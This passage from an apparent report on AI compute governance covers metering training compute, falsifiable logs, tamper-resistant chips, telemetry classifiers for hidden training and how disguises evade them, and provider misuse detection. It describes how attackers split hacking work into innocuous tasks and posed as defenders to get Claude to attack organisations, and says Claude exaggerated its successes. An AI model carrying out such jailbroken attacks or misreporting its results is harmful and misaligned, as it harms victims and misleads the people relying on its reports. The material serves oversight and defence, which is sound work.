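Idle chips are the source of error that is easiest to see in public data. *Research Computing at CDS* (Boston University, 2026) reports that the university's researchers reserved 49,437 GPU-hours on a shared pool between July and September 2026 and used 26,601 of them, or 54%. Those 77 researchers ran mostly small jobs, and a company paying for 512 H100s would probably waste less. But if the company also used only 54% of its reserved hours, and its chips achieved 40% of peak while busy, its overall utilisation would be about 22% and the month's total would fall to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

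The two percentages are easy to confuse because people call both utilisation. A monitoring tool may report a GPU as 100% utilised if it was doing something throughout the period, even if it spent most of that time waiting for data from memory. A provider that puts this figure into the formula will overestimate how much arithmetic the job did.

Lower-precision arithmetic causes an error in the opposite direction. An H100 can do dense 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the company used 8-bit arithmetic throughout and still reached 40% of the peak, it would perform 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP in a month and reach the threshold in nine and a half months. Real training runs usually mix precisions, so the total would probably fall between the two estimates. Slurm's record doesn't include the precision, so a provider that wants a true ceiling should use the chip's highest rate in any format.

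Records that count whole nodes overstate a job's use when jobs share nodes. A job that takes one GPU on each of 64 eight-GPU nodes uses 64 GPUs, but a meter that counts nodes and multiplies by eight will show 512. Slurm avoids this error if administrators have configured it to count GPUs.

Restarts make it harder to decide which operations should count. Training jobs on hundreds of chips fail from time to time, so the software regularly saves its progress and resumes from the last saved copy. If the company's job failed 20 times in the month and lost three hours each time, 60 of its 720 hours would go into work that it had to repeat. The chips would perform operations during those hours that contributed nothing to the finished model. A crash can also leave a false record. ManKier's *sacctmgr*, a copy of the manual for Slurm's administration tool, describes a command that lists "runaway" jobs,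 which the database still shows as running although the cluster no longer has a record of them.

Many clusters limit how long a job can last, so one training run may appear as dozens of jobs. The company's run is 30 jobs of 12,288 GPU-hours each, and someone looking only for large single jobs would underestimate it by a factor of 30. A legal total can also include work outside the main run. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European estimate covers the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Generating that data is inference, and may have happened months earlier. To calculate this total, the provider would have to work out each job's type and then learn from the customer which jobs belonged to the same model.

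If the provider can't measure each job's compute, it can use the customer's total as an upper limit. After one month, the company in the example is far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold under any of these assumptions, so the provider doesn't need more precise measurements. After twelve months at the same rate, the estimated total is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 20% utilisation, but 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 60%. The provider would then need better measurements to know whether the company had crossed the threshold.

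### Reading the chip's own counters

The provider can get some of these measurements from the GPU's built-in counters, which NVIDIA's monitoring software can summarise for each job. NVIDIA's *dcgmGpuUsageInfo_t Struct Reference* lists power draw, clock speed, the share of time the processing units were busy, and the data sent between the GPU and the rest of the machine. Slurm can also store GPU utilisation and memory use alongside its job records.

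These readings help correct several of the errors. A chip that drew little power and showed no activity for a week was probably idle. The software also records how long a chip ran at a reduced clock speed to stay within its power limit, which lowers its peak throughput. Instruction counts can replace the assumed utilisation with an estimate closer to a measurement, particularly if they separate 8-bit from 16-bit operations.

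Power is a less direct measure. Heim and colleagues warn that it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations, although a provider could calibrate the relationship for a particular chip. They also suggest estimating operations from the traffic between a chip and its memory. This would need calibration too, since some programs do far more arithmetic on each piece of data than others.

Even a perfect operation count would include work repeated after a restart and wouldn't show which model the work was for. Providers that sell virtual machines may also have trouble getting the readings. If the customer controls the GPU's driver, the provider may need the customer to install a monitoring program and trust what it reports. Heim and colleagues say that some providers already collect detailed readings from each node, and recommend that terms of service state clearly what data the provider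 collects and how it uses them.

### Who could falsify each meter

A tenant has very little influence over scheduler logs or bills, but more over chip readings, because it chooses the program that the chips run. It can disguise training by adding pointless calculations or long pauses, though this would waste time on expensive hardware. If the readings come from inside its own virtual machine, the tenant may be able to change them without altering the job.

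Some project staff have more power over the logs than ordinary users do. Slurm lets a site appoint account coordinators, who can, according to ManKier, move jobs from one account to another within the part of the organisation they manage. A dishonest coordinator could move a friend's training job to a project with unused hours. The cluster's total usage would still be right, but the logs would attribute the job to the wrong project.

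Administrators can falsify much more. Slurm's tool lets them change the resources recorded for a finished job, so they could change a record of 512 GPUs to 51. This power has legitimate uses, such as correcting a charge after a hardware failure.

Sending the records to a central repository gives only limited protection. A signature on an APEL message proves which site sent it, but the site could have signed a false number. Sites also send a monthly count of their jobs, which the repository can compare with the records it has received. This would reveal a lost message, but not a job that the site had deleted from its own database before counting. The planned comparison with experiments' records is a stronger check, because the physicists keep their own lists of jobs, which the site can't edit.

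### Meters designed to resist tampering

If a regulator doesn't trust the provider, it could ask for a report that the chip itself has signed. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how this might work:

1. A security module on the chip creates a pair of keys. The private key stays on the chip, and the regulator receives the public key before any measurement begins.
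2. A meter counts clock cycles or some other sign of computing activity.
3. A protected area of the chip, which the provider's own software can't read or change, collects the count.
4. The security module signs the count with the private key.
5. The regulator checks the signature with the public key.

The signature protects the count only after the chip has signed it. Someone who tampered with the meter could get a valid signature on a false count, and someone who extracted the private key could invent reports without using the chip. A meter that counted clock cycles would show that a chip was running, but the regulator would still have to guess how much arithmetic the chip did in each cycle.

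Accurate meters can also give an incomplete total. Signed reports from 512 chips don't prove that the company wasn't using another 512 for the same model. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want chips to be able to prove which other chips they are connected to. That would help within one cluster, but a developer could still divide its work among several clusters.

Ansari compares three designs. One would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and an allowance that falls as the chip computes. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each would be physically exposed. Another would put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors every instruction and data transfer. This processor would be easier to protect, but an attacker who broke it would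 defeat the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

The cheapest design would adapt the counters that chips already have, although these are vulnerable to a provider that controls the firmware. Ansari suggests using them for domestic regulation while providers cooperate, and developing the guarantee processor for cases that need more assurance. This seems reasonable, but a domestic provider might stop cooperating once an accurate count threatened a large contract.

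The three kinds of meter were at very different stages in 2026:

| Meter | What a tenant could do | What a provider could do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs and bills | Almost nothing without breaking in | Edit or leave out records | In routine use |
| Chip counters read by the provider | Disguise the job, or change readings taken inside its own virtual machine | Change the firmware or edit the results | Built into current chips and used by some providers |
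| Tamper-resistant meters with signed reports | Disguise the job or divide it among clusters | Attack the meter or key, or leave some chips out | Research designs with no working prototype in Ansari's April review |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. That would avoid waiting for a new generation of chips to replace the old one. Ansari's review suggests that this hadn't happened by April 2026, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because it assumed a determined effort.

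Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to check a provider without new chips. Inspectors count the GPUs in a data centre, and the provider keeps a register of what each one did. The inspectors then verify some of the declared jobs, for instance by rerunning parts of them in a data centre that both sides trust. If they can account for enough of the available GPU-hours, the remainder will be too small to hide a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart admit that finding a data centre trusted by rival governments would be very difficult.

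Suppose a data centre has 2,000 H100s, which gives it 1,440,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for all but 240,000. At the dense 8-bit peak, the GPUs could have performed at most 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the missing hours, well below 10^25. But if the same number went missing every month, the total could pass 10^25 in six months, so the inspectors would have to keep a running total of the unexplained hours.

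## Recognising AI training and other workloads from telemetry and power

Inspectors would be left with fewer unexplained hours if they could tell what kind of work the chips had been doing. A provider has the same difficulty telling what a large customer's GPU-hours were used for. Reading the customer's code would usually show this, but many customers wouldn't allow it. The alternative is workload classification, which means inferring the kind of computation from telemetry, the readings a provider can take while a job runs, such as power draw, memory use and clock speed.

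### Why jobs leave different traces

Training a language model repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they work out how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to the errors, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimiser update, they adjust those numbers. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much energy for the same amount of text, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

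The training cycle shows up in the power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update distinguishes training most clearly. The update seems to be limited by how fast the chip can move data through its memory, so the arithmetic units do less work and the power dips. When many chips train one model together, they also have to pause and exchange results before the next cycle. As a result, power falls by around 30% on all the chips at the same time, roughly once a second.

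Inference follows a less regular pattern than training. A chatbot's users send requests at irregular times, and the serving software adds and removes requests at every step. Processing a prompt takes a short burst of heavy arithmetic, while generating the answer draws less power.

Mining programs use as much of the hardware as they can, so their readings tend to be high and steady. Scientific programs vary the most. A simulation may have its own cycle, in which the chips calculate one time step, exchange results and start the next.

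A single reading often can't distinguish training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 workload configurations on an H100, almost all of them inference, and compared how much arithmetic each did with how much data it moved. They found that 101 fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the readings over time.

### How readings become a probability

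Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works like this:

1. Once a second, NVIDIA's management software reports nine readings from each GPU. They are how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, the memory in use, the power, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves.
2. The classifier's software cuts the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 statistics for each window, such as the average power, how much it varies, and whether it rises and falls at regular intervals.
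3. It passes the statistics to 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount. The software has learned the questions from examples that people labelled as training or something else.
4. The trees' combined vote gives a probability. If 340 of the 400 chose training, it would be about 85%.
5. The provider flags the window if the probability is above a threshold that it has chosen.

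A lower threshold catches more training but also flags more honest customers. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to set it low, and a cloud company to set it higher to avoid accusing its customers.

The classifier's test set contained 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip a generation newer than the H100. It included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, such as simulations, video rendering, mining and idle chips. The training runs included 421 that were disguised, but the examples used to build the classifier had included similar disguises.

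The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Its accuracy improves on the 95% that Ansari cites for older classifiers on data from an MIT computing centre, although the two tests used different jobs.

The classifier's accuracy on undisguised jobs also stayed above 99% when Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a GPU model they had left out of the training examples. But a classifier trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, so a provider would need examples from a range of hardware.

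The experiments were small compared with commercial training. No run used more than eight GPUs, and the runs lasted less than three minutes on average. The collection also left out some common data-centre work, such as a model serving many users at once. A provider could expect to encounter jobs of kinds that were not in the classifier's training data.

### Measuring power from outside the chip

Software reports the nine readings, so whoever controls that software may be able to falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200, a data-centre GPU similar to the H100 but with more memory. They recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 million measurements a second.

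The traces covered 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI tasks. The classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. Guessing "training" every time would have scored 55%.

The test was harder than everyday use in one respect, because all the inference consisted of processing prompts, which resembles training more than generating answers does. But the non-AI tasks were mostly short operations such as sorting numbers or multiplying matrices, and included no complete scientific programs or cryptocurrency mining. The result also comes from a single GPU, and fitting a probe to every GPU in a large cluster would take a lot of work.

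Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked at a single meter for a whole site. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one. A large job took 90% of the computing power, and small training jobs took the rest. The large job was training in half the simulations and inference in the other half.

Kimpson and colleagues search for the roughly once-a-second rhythm using a technique adapted from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, which follows a signal as its frequency changes. In a real cluster the rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for a fixed rhythm soon stops matching it. In the simulations, a fixed-rhythm test detected 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The adapted technique detected between 96% and 100% of the runs from five minutes of readings,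 with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of the inference simulations.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Half-hourly electricity readings would be useless for detection, although they could still show how much energy the site used.

The 1% false-alarm rate applies only if non-training workloads resemble the simulated inference. In a separate test of three classifiers, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads they counted as non-training, including a non-AI program with a training-like cycle, a chip's power-management system switching up and down, and an inference service receiving requests at regular intervals. All three classifiers labelled at least 97% of these traces as training. Some scientific simulations on a national supercomputer might well set off the same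 false alarm.

Kimpson and colleagues have supplied some of the error rates that Ansari found missing in April 2026, but nobody has yet published one for a real site that runs both AI and scientific work.

### Cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining should be easier to recognise on an AI cluster than a forbidden training run, because it is so different from the cluster's legitimate jobs. The recorded incidents suggest that centres weren't looking for it. An odd network connection exposed the bitcoin miner on American university machines, and the attackers at the site CERN described had mined for months before anyone noticed.

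Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, recognised mining from a processor's hardware performance counters (the "HPC" in their title). They recorded how mining programs affected each type of processor and trained a classifier on these profiles. The classifier worked well on samples of only five seconds. Each new processor needs new profiles, but manufacturers release few enough for this to be manageable. Checking every program takes time, so they suggest starting with those that use the most resources. This would help less on a supercomputer, where most jobs use as much as they can.

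Other evidence is more limited. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) tested readings from NVIDIA's management software on only one consumer graphics card. It compared three configurations of a mining program with a 3D design tool, a graphics benchmark and a video game, none of which is a typical supercomputer job.

Rahman and Tajdari's 36 mining runs used more relevant hardware, but their classifier has no separate label for mining, so it can show only that a job isn't AI. That result would be suspicious in a project with an award to train a language model, but it wouldn't help detect mining in a physics project. GPU readings would also miss mining on a cluster's CPUs.

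### False alarms among 10,000 jobs

Suppose that users declare 10,000 jobs in a month as something other than training, and that 100 of these are in fact training. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would produce:

- about 99 true alarms, which is 98.9% of the 100 undeclared training jobs
- about 303 false alarms, which is 3.06% of the 9,900 honest jobs

Only a quarter of the 402 alarms would be real. At an hour each, one person would need about ten weeks to check a month's alarms, and would spend most of that time on honest users.

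In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97% of the windows that the classifier labelled as training really were training. The share is lower in this example because only 1% of the jobs are training, compared with more than 60% of the runs in their test. If only 10 of the 10,000 jobs were undeclared training, the same classifier would give about 10 true alarms and 306 false ones.

An alarm of this kind justifies asking the user a question but would be poor grounds for closing an account, especially if the provider never tells the user what triggered it.

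Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training. If a higher threshold caught 90% of training and wrongly flagged 0.3% of other jobs (both figures invented), it would produce 90 true alarms and 30 false ones. A provider would have to measure these rates on its own customers' jobs, because its mix of work will differ from the researchers'.

### Watching for longer

The published error rates apply to 30-second windows, and most jobs last much longer. A one-hour job contains 120 non-overlapping windows. If errors were independent, a provider that flagged every job with at least one training-like window would flag almost 98% of honest one-hour jobs. If it instead required most of the windows to look like training, it would flag almost none of them.

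In practice, the errors won't be independent. An inference service that resembles training at ten o'clock will probably still resemble it at eleven. Longer observation therefore reduces chance errors, but it doesn't help with a legitimate job that always looks like training.

Kimpson and colleagues designed a test that can run for as long as a verifier likes. It scores each five-minute window and compares the score with those of 5,000 windows from simulated sites without the large training run. If a proportion p of those windows score at least as high, the test multiplies the evidence so far by 1/(2√p). A score that only 1% reach multiplies the evidence by 5, while one that half reach multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off when the evidence passes 1,000, so five scores in a row at the 1% level would be enough.

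They set this test to give a false alarm on about 0.1% of runs. Over 2,000 simulated days without the large training run, it gave three false alarms. An alarm triggered by any single window at the 1% level would go off about three times a day at every honest site. In the worst case they found, where the operator was disguising the training, the test detected 87% of runs within a day.

At those rates, 10,000 monitored runs that included 100 of hidden training would give 87 true alarms and about 10 false ones. That is much better than 99 true alarms and 303 false ones, but the rates come from a simulation in which honest sites behave as the model predicts. They also apply to whole sites with one dominant job, so a provider with thousands of small jobs behind one meter couldn't expect the same rates.

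### Comparing alarms with declared work

The example of 10,000 jobs left out jobs that openly train models, and an AI cluster may run thousands of these. If it ran another 5,000 of them that month, the classifier would correctly flag about 4,945, and the 99 alarms that mattered would be hard to find among more than 5,300.

A list of declared workloads solves this problem, because the provider can look only at jobs whose readings don't match their declared type. Staff can also ask a user for evidence of the declared workload, such as some of the video from a rendering job.

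Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to a customer's code would make classification more reliable, because the provider would have correctly labelled readings from that customer's own programs. This could suit a few large customers with contracts, but it would be excessive for a student with an entry-level award, whose total computing is too small to reach the legal thresholds.

The declarations have to be specific to be useful, because a customer that declares "training" for every job will never cause a mismatch, whatever it trains.

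### When someone disguises the training

All three studies included operators who tried to make training look like something else. The results depend heavily on whether the classifier was trained on examples of the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari's original classifier, trained only on ordinary jobs, missed one disguise every time. After they added examples of the disguises to its training data, it recognised all of them. The table gives results for disguises that were not in the classifier's training data, except in Kimpson and colleagues' study, where the detector doesn't learn from examples of disguise.

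| Study | Most disguises | Hardest disguise | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 95.2% detected on average | 43% to 87% detected | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% detected for three of the four | 48% to 88% detected, depending on the model; at least 98% with an extra rule | Training ran 28% to 69% slower |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 95% of five-minute windows detected in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of windows detected, but 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computing for the same result |

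In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, the person disguising the job had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. The average detection rate, including these cases, was 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2%, but that figure is the accuracy on the whole collection. Their extra rule caused some additional false alarms when they tested it on recordings they had not used to set it.

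Training on several GPUs was harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even when the disguise was new. This is encouraging for detecting very large runs, but the largest of these tests used eight GPUs, and a very large run might use tens of thousands.

The cost of disguising a training run may deter people as much as the risk of detection. If a run would normally cost £10 million, 93% more computing would add £9.3 million. The customer would also use almost twice as many GPU-hours, which the provider's ordinary meter would record. But a government with its own chips might accept that cost. Kimpson and colleagues measured the 93% increase on a very small model, so the figure for a large one could be quite different.

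Some training would probably still escape detection. In 26 of the 200 simulated runs with the hardest disguise, the test raised no alarm during a full day of observation, and Kimpson and colleagues expect that it never would for 25 of those.

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying workloads from power and similar readings would be difficult if a government was determined to cheat. They were more hopeful about limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips, for example a group of 128. The group could still send out text answers, but not the much larger updates it would need to exchange with other groups to train efficiently. This method relies on physical limits rather than on recognising a pattern, though inspectors would need access to the building to check that the limits were in place.

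The studies also differ in their assumptions about who can be trusted. Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody can falsify the nine readings. This is reasonable if an honest provider collects them with its own software, but guarding against a dishonest provider would require tamper-resistant meters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh, 2026) explores what can be learned when neither the chip nor the machine around it is trustworthy. The method measures timing and memory behaviour that changes when a GPU is busy, which gives statistical signs of activity rather than an exact record.

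### Training and harm

None of these results shows what a model is being trained for. A model that predicts which proteins would make good vaccines and one that predicts which would make good toxins could be the same size, run on the same chips and produce the same readings.

Classification can't find harmful inference either, because a request for malicious software gets the same label as millions of harmless requests.

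The label doesn't show how large a training run is. All the language-model training that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded was fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. A few minutes of fine-tuning gets the same label as a training run that lasts for months. To apply a legal threshold, the provider still has to combine the label with the GPU-hours and an estimate of utilisation.

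A classifier is therefore most useful where a rule depends on the kind of work rather than its purpose. It can help show that a customer who promised only to run finished models is training a new one. Finding out whether the new model is dangerous requires examining the model, its training data or the people behind it.

### What the readings reveal about customers

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, training data or part of the model. That is an advantage over inspecting a customer's files, but anyone with the readings can still tell when the customer trains, for how long and with how much memory. A competitor would like to know when a company had started a large training run, and some cloud providers develop competing models themselves.

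Very fast measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to recover the structure and internal numbers of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text. Their own classifier needs much less detail, and its accuracy fell only from 97% to 95% when they reduced the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256. A provider could therefore record at a lower rate and delete the readings once it had labelled the workload.

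### What encrypted computing hides from the provider

Customers who don't want to trust the provider at all can use confidential computing. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the provider never has. The GPU starts in a protected mode and exchanges only encrypted data with the processor. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer can check a signed report showing that the hardware is genuine and the expected software is running.

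*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's design treats the provider's own administrators as possible attackers. The design doesn't stop them from switching the machine off, so a provider can still end a job that breaks its rules. It also doesn't protect against someone who opens the chip's packaging to read the signals inside.

The protection depends on the chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the data sent directly between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

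Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same jobs with and without encryption. Their results and the design of the system suggest that a provider's view would change like this:

| Information | With confidential computing |
|---|---|
| GPUs reserved and hours used | Still visible, because the provider assigns the machines |
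| Power measured outside the chip | Still visible; encryption had little effect on energy use |
| The nine chip readings | Probably available only if the customer passes them on, because the GPU's driver runs inside the encrypted machine |
| Detailed records of each operation on the GPU | Unavailable; NVIDIA disables this kind of tracing to prevent leaks |
| Code, training data, requests and answers | Hidden |

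Outside power measurements become more valuable when customers use encryption, but none of the three classification studies reports a test with encryption switched on. Encryption delays the exchange of data between chips, which might change the timing patterns a classifier has learned to recognise, so a provider would need new training examples.

This secrecy slows workloads less than it used to. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% for well-configured inference and 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the slowdown looks small, but they made each comparison on the same machine with the same data. Software that isn't set up for encryption can still lose 30% to 40% of its speed. At the lower figures, a hospital or bank has little reason not to use encryption, so a provider couldn't treat it as a sign of bad intent.

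The same technology could also give the provider better evidence. A customer could agree to run a small monitoring program inside its encrypted machine, and the signed report would show that the customer had started the agreed version. The program could pass on the nine readings, or just the label, without exposing the customer's data. Both sides would have to trust the chip makers, though. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA keeps much of the system secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

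## Access to hosted models, account limits and misuse detection

Confidential computing can hide a tenant's code and data from the company that owns the chips, but a company that serves a hosted model processes every request in readable form. It is harder for that company to work out who sent the requests and which ones are related.

### API keys, text tokens and rate limits

A customer opens an account with an email address and a way to pay. She can then type into a web page or create an API key, which her own software sends with every request. At OpenAI, each key belongs to one organisation and one project within it, according to the company's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. But if a travel company runs a public chatbot on one key, the provider may see the chatbot's thousands of users as a single customer.

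Providers generally charge for the amount of text processed rather than for time. A model splits text into short words and parts of longer ones, which developers call tokens. These are unrelated to the access tokens used on research grids. If the customer sends 2,000 tokens of program code and gets 500 back, she pays for both, usually at a higher rate for the answer.

This is a sensible way to bill, but it doesn't measure computing directly. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each text token, a third as many as training. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the 2,500 text tokens would take about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP, or a third of a second on one H100 at its peak 16-bit rate. An outsider would need to know the model's size to calculate this, and companies rarely publish it for their most capable models.

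Providers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can make or how many text tokens it can use in a given period, such as a minute. These limits stop one customer from crowding out the others and slow down anyone who steals a key. A customer can exceed the limit without asking the provider by opening more accounts.

### How long the provider keeps requests

A provider can check each request as it arrives, but it can compare that request with earlier ones only if it has kept some record of them. Many businesses don't want providers to keep their data. Under the arrangement described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI doesn't keep approved customers' prompts and answers after it has processed the request. The safety checks compatible with this arrangement were applied to each interaction separately, and OpenAI acknowledged that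 some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

In August 2026 the two largest American developers took different approaches to detecting misuse while protecting customers' privacy. Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models, to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It later planned to let some companies store the data themselves. OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. This is better for privacy, but a warning gives an investigator much less information than the conversation would.

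OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer while it investigates a severe risk. Its staff may then review content that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest businesses but also gives anyone misusing the service time to leave.

### From sign-up to suspension

Providers mostly detect misuse by combining signals that would prove little separately. The usual chain looks like this:

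1. At sign-up, the provider sees an email address, a payment method and a network address. One group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections relayed through home broadband.
2. Software looks for accounts that belong together because they share payment methods or network addresses, or send similar requests at coordinated times.
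3. Classifiers score requests and answers for signs of a particular kind of misuse, such as writing malicious software.
4. Investigators review the suspicious activity and try to establish who is behind it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists tips from partners and public reports as other ways an investigation can start.
5. The provider bans the accounts or restricts them. Anthropic sometimes demands an identity check and bans accounts that fail it. OpenAI can make a model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk.
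6. The provider may warn victims, other developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

Human review is feasible only if the classifiers rarely flag legitimate requests. If a service handled 100 million requests a day and a classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 (both figures are invented), investigators would face 10,000 false alarms daily. They can prioritise accounts with many flags or links to banned accounts.

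There is little public evidence on how much misuse this chain catches. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through both automated safeguards and human investigations, according to its notes on the data. The analysis covered only cases with enough detail to study, so the figure does not show how many accounts Anthropic banned in total or how many attackers escaped detection.

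### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that collected enough answers could do it too, and save much of the cost of developing the same abilities itself.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests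 with other customers' ordinary requests.

Many of the prompts would have looked harmless on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic used different evidence to link each set of accounts to a company. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent coordinated traffic in identical patterns, and Anthropic traced request metadata to particular researchers. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the activity with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

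By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It put Alibaba's at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, the largest it had measured. Dividing the published figures by the number of accounts shows why a limit on each account would have done little:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Rough average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 850 |
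| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

Even Alibaba's average is only about one request every 100 seconds. A programmer whose coding assistant sends a request for each small step could plausibly match that for much of a working day. An account in Moonshot's network would have looked like an occasional Claude user's.

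Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban the whole group, because a proxy service soon replaces any single account. This worked only temporarily against Alibaba, which moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a link between two accounts may show only that they use the same proxy service.

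Anthropic has also made the answers less useful for copying. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Moonshot and DeepSeek got round an earlier form of this protection by saving the coded reference that Claude returned for its hidden reasoning, then persuading Claude to turn it back into text in a new session. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a method attackers had often used to expose the reasoning.

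Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported the February claims as allegations. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. It said other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, but published none of the request data behind the attributions. The finding that thousands of accounts acted together seems quite secure, because a provider can see that in its own records. Identifying the company behind the accounts requires more inference.

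### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company detected the group in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful.

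The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands as well as write text. Their own software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

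The attack was eventually detected because of its persistence. At the attack's peak, Claude was performing several operations a second, far faster than a person could direct. Speed alone wouldn't have identified it as an attack, since plenty of legitimate software sends requests that quickly. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and told the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers and began working on ways to detect attacks earlier.

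This case supports keeping some history of requests, because checking each job separately had failed. It is weaker evidence of how much damage the hackers did. Anthropic didn't name the victims, and it could see only the part of the operation that used Claude. It also found that Claude had exaggerated its successes to the hackers, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work.

### Attacks run on stolen keys

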